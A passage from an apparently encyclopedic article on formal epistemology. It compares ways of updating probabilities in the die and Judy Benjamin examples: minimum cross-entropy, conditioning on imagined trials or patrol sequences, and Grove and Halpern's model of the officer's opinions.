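Suppose instead that a manufacturer guarantees that a die will average 4.5 in the long run. This is information about how the die is loaded, so an agent who was certain that the die was fair would have to reject it as false. An agent who can accept it must have some opinion about how the die might be loaded, and the result of conditioning depends on that opinion. The many-trials theorem therefore supports the rule when the information is an observed average and the question is about one of the observed trials, but not when the information is an expected value. Philosophers usually state the die example in terms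 of an expected value. Uffink considers the choice of constraint rule crucial to deciding whether maximum entropy and conditioning conflict.

### Imaginary trials

In *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict* (2015), the statistician David Bickel uses the same mathematics without any observed trials. He considers people who find that their prior is inadequate and learn only that a better one lies within some set. For example, a doctor gives a treatment a 0.5 probability of working, then hears from two trusted experts who put it at 0.7 and 0.9. The doctor has no time to model how the experts formed their opinions, and decides to adopt some probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

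Bickel imagines many independent draws from the original prior and conditions on their frequencies falling in the acceptable set. Here the doctor imagines a long series of treatments, each with a 0.5 chance of working, and supposes that between 70% and 90% of them worked. As the number of imagined treatments grows, it becomes almost certain, given this supposition, that close to 70% of them worked, so the doctor adopts 0.7. In general, this method gives the minimum cross-entropy update. The draws are only a mathematical device, so their number can grow without limit and the doctor needs no further data.

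Bickel's method has some advantages over averaging the experts' opinions. If the experts had said 0.4 and 0.9, the doctor's 0.5 would already be acceptable and would stay the same, whereas averaging would move it to 0.65. The doctor also gets the same result by revising the prior before or after conditioning on ordinary data. Bickel concedes that a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable priors is an idealisation, and extends the method to uncertain boundaries.

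An agent can reach the update by conditioning with this method, but that is weak support for the rule, since Diaconis and Zabell showed that almost any change of opinion can come from conditioning in some larger space. The answer also depends on the choice of imaginary trials. If the doctor had imagined that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely to be right, conditioning on the range from 0.7 to 0.9 would have given 0.8. Two experts who both think the treatment is likely to work may well know something that independent draws from the doctor's own prior do not represent.

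### Counting patrols

We can change the Judy Benjamin story so that the officer's message is an observed average. Suppose 20 patrols got lost, and each was equally likely to land in any of the four areas, independently of the others. The officer has a record of where they all landed but doesn't know which patrol is Judy's. He tells her that exactly three quarters of the patrols in Red landed in the headquarters area.

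This split is possible only if the number of patrols in Red is a multiple of four. The table shows how the report changes the probability of each number.

| Patrols in Red | Probability before the report | Probability of an exact 3 to 1 split | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.629 |
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.309 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

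Red was equally likely at first to contain eight patrols or twelve, but a lopsided split is more likely among eight than among twelve. The report therefore makes smaller numbers in Red more probable. Judy's patrol is equally likely to be any of the 20, so her probability of being in Red falls to the expected share of patrols there, about 0.453.

With many more patrols, the same kind of calculation gives almost exactly the minimum cross-entropy answer. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, represents Judy's situation by sequences of areas and treats all sequences that fit the report as equally likely. Suppose a sequence has N entries and a fraction r of them are Red. The number of such sequences that fit the report is the product of three numbers: the ways of choosing which entries are Red, the ways of splitting the Red entries 3 to 1, and 2 for each Blue entry. For large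 N, the logarithm of this product, divided by N, is approximately

h(r) + r h(3/4) + (1 − r) log 2,

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

log( r/(1 − r) ) = h(3/4) − log 2.

The right side is −K, where K is 0.131, the relative entropy of a 3 to 1 split with respect to an even split. The odds of Red to Blue are therefore exp(−K), the same as when Judy minimised D(Q,P), and r is about 0.467. Almost all the sequences that fit the report have a Red share close to 0.467.

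Lukits's count of rectangles on the map was similar, but each rectangle could appear in a collection only once, so the count gave Blue a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.533.

In this model, nearly every report lowers the probability of Red, yet the averaging requirement holds. Judy starts out almost certain that the officer's figure will be close to 1/2, just as someone who is sure a die is fair expects it to average 3.5. With 1,000 patrols, the probability that at least three quarters of those in Red are in the headquarters area is below 10⁻²⁷. On hearing such a report, Judy should suspect that the patrols did not land at random, perhaps because the pilots flying to Red were aiming for the headquarters. With 20 patrols the report would be much less surprising, but conditioning would give Red a probability of 0.453, not the rule's 0.467.

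### The officer's opinion

Grove and Halpern obtain 1/2 by conditioning in a different space, where each possibility is an opinion the officer might hold, consisting of four probabilities that add up to 1. He gives probability r₁ to the Red headquarters area and r₂ to the Red Second Company area. Before the message, Judy considers all such opinions equally likely. She also trusts the officer, meaning that her own probability for any area is the average of the probabilities he might give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

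The result follows from the uniform distribution over these opinions. If Judy knew the total probability that the officer gave to Red, she would consider every way of dividing it between the two Red areas equally likely, whatever the total was. She therefore learns nothing about the total from how he divides it, and the average total stays at 1/2 for every figure he could report.

Grove and Halpern say that this requires several assumptions that aren't in the story. Judy has to assume that the officer would always have sent a message of this form, filling in whatever odds he believed. If he could have sent other kinds of message, she might infer that this was the most important thing he knew. That inference would be risky too, because the radio went dead before he finished. They also concede that "all opinions equally likely" has no unique meaning when there are infinitely many possible opinions.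 For instance, a uniform distribution over the officer's four probabilities is not uniform over their squares.

*Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk*, a 2026 dissertation by the philosopher Boning Yu, works out one of these alternatives, which Grove and Halpern had mentioned in passing. In this two-stage setup, the probability of Red, the headquarters area's share of Red, and its share of Blue are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The officer's message fixes the share within Red at 3/4 and doesn't affect the other two, so the probability of Red stays at 1/2.

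The two models assign the same probabilities to Judy's location but different ones to the officer's beliefs. Yu's example is the chance, before the message, that the officer gives Red a probability of at most 1/10. This is 0.1 in the two-stage model and 0.028 in Grove and Halpern's, because most ways of distributing probability over four areas give each half a substantial share.

### How the officer rounds his figures

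In both models the officer's exact figure has probability zero, because it is one of infinitely many values he could have reported. Judy can instead condition on a narrow band around the figure and take the limit as the band shrinks. Grove and Halpern use the band in which the share r₁/(r₁ + r₂) is within a small distance of 3/4. They note that the choice of band matters, because conditioning on different bands that shrink to the same exact event can give different answers.

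For example, a share of 3/4 is the same as r₁ − 3r₂ = 0, so Judy could also use the band where r₁ − 3r₂ is within a small distance e of zero. If r is the officer's total for Red, then r₂ = r − r₁, and the condition says that 4r₁ − 3r is between −e and e. This restricts r₁ to a range of length e/2. Given the total, r₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to r, so it falls in this range with probability e/(2r). Conditioning on the band therefore gives more weight to officers with a small total for Red. In Grove and Halpern's model, the total has a density of 6r(1 − r) before the message. Multiplying by e/(2r) leaves a density proportional to 1 − r, so the average total after the message is 1/3.

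With a band around the share, the average stays at 1/2, because the range the band allows for r₁ is proportional to r, which cancels the r in the denominator.

The same change of band has an even larger effect in the two-stage model, where small totals are more common. The probability of Red is about 0.16 with e = 0.01 and about 0.12 with e = 0.001, and it falls towards 0 as the band shrinks. Long sequences of areas give 0.467 with either band, because the number of sequences varies so steeply with the Red share that the width of the band hardly matters.

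| Space | Narrow band around the share | Narrow band around r₁ − 3r₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Long sequences of areas | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| The officer's opinion, all equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The officer's opinion, in two stages | 1/2 | 0 |

Each band fits a way the officer might arrive at his report. If he works out his share to many decimal places and rounds it before speaking, Judy should use the band around the share. Suppose instead that he thinks only in whole percentages and says "3 to 1" only when the odds are exactly that, such as 30% and 10%. If all sets of four whole percentages that add up to 100 were equally likely, the average probability of Red among the sets with odds of exactly 3 to 1 would be about 0.35, close to the 1/3 in the table.

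Grove and Halpern's choice seems more natural, because the officer announced odds and people generally round such figures. But their answer depends on this detail of his behaviour, which Judy cannot check.

The choice of band also helps explain the dispute about the extreme case, where the officer says that if the patrol is in Red, it is certainly in the headquarters area. If he means that he gives the Red Second Company area a tiny probability, Grove and Halpern's model gives Red 1/3, as Williams does. If he means that the Second Company area has a tiny share of whatever probability he gives to Red, the model gives Red 1/2.

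### Charity towards the informant

Vasudevan uses the sequence model to argue that when Judy follows the rule, she is being charitable to her informant by assuming that his report leaves out nothing relevant. The usual explanation is that she is trying to remain as uncertain as the evidence allows. In the model, the charitable assumption means that any two sequences with the same share of Red patrols in the headquarters area are equally likely.

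Van Campenhout and Cover give a similar explanation of the rule's success in physics. They suppose that an observer has picked out a function containing all the useful information in each trial, and that the trials are otherwise as random as possible. Physicists have good grounds for supposing this when the function is energy, but Judy has much weaker grounds for supposing it of the officer's figure. If he has a record of where the patrols landed, he can probably also see how many landed in Red. That is what she wants to know, so he would have told her if he were leaving out nothing relevant.

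McCutcheon replied to Vasudevan with a new example that supports Douven and Romeijn's method of minimising D(P,Q), which keeps Red at 1/2. McCutcheon compares this example with the one that led Vasudevan to the idea of charity, and reaches a different account of what the rule implicitly assumes.

Yu objects that charity doesn't distinguish the two answers. In Grove and Halpern's model, Judy also treats the possibilities that fit the report alike, since all the opinions in the narrow band around the share remain equally likely. So if equal treatment counts as charity in Vasudevan's model, it counts as charity in theirs too. Yu makes the same point about caution, which people often cite in favour of the answer 1/2. Both models start with all the possibilities of a chosen kind, spread probability evenly over them and then condition. They differ in the kind of possibility, which is a list of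 areas in Vasudevan's model and an opinion about the areas in Grove and Halpern's.

This objection refutes the idea that Judy has to be more charitable to reach 0.467 than to reach 1/2, but it doesn't show that the two assumptions are equally reasonable. If she treats long sequences as equally likely, she is almost certain before the message that the officer's figure will be close to 1/2, whereas treating his opinions as equally likely leaves her open to any figure. He said 3/4, so the second assumption fits what she heard far better.

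### What the story leaves out

Yu concludes that the story doesn't determine which space Judy should condition in, because it gives her probabilities for the four areas and the figure the officer reported, but not the process that produced them. If Judy knew that someone had first fixed the chance of Red and then divided each side's chance between its two areas, the two-stage model would be appropriate. If she knew that the figure came from something like a long series of independent drops, she should use sequences. Yu thinks accuracy can favour one model over another only when the story includes such facts.

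*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* instead holds that the rational response to news like Judy's is a family of probabilities. On Yu's account, the missing information is about the world, and Judy could in principle ask for it. She could also already have opinions about it. Suppose she thinks the figure is equally likely to have come from a long record of random drops or from an officer whose opinion could have been anything. She can then work out how probable each source made a figure close to 3/4. A long record of random drops would almost never produce one, so she should be nearly certain that the figure came from the officer and keep the probability of Red very close to 1/2.
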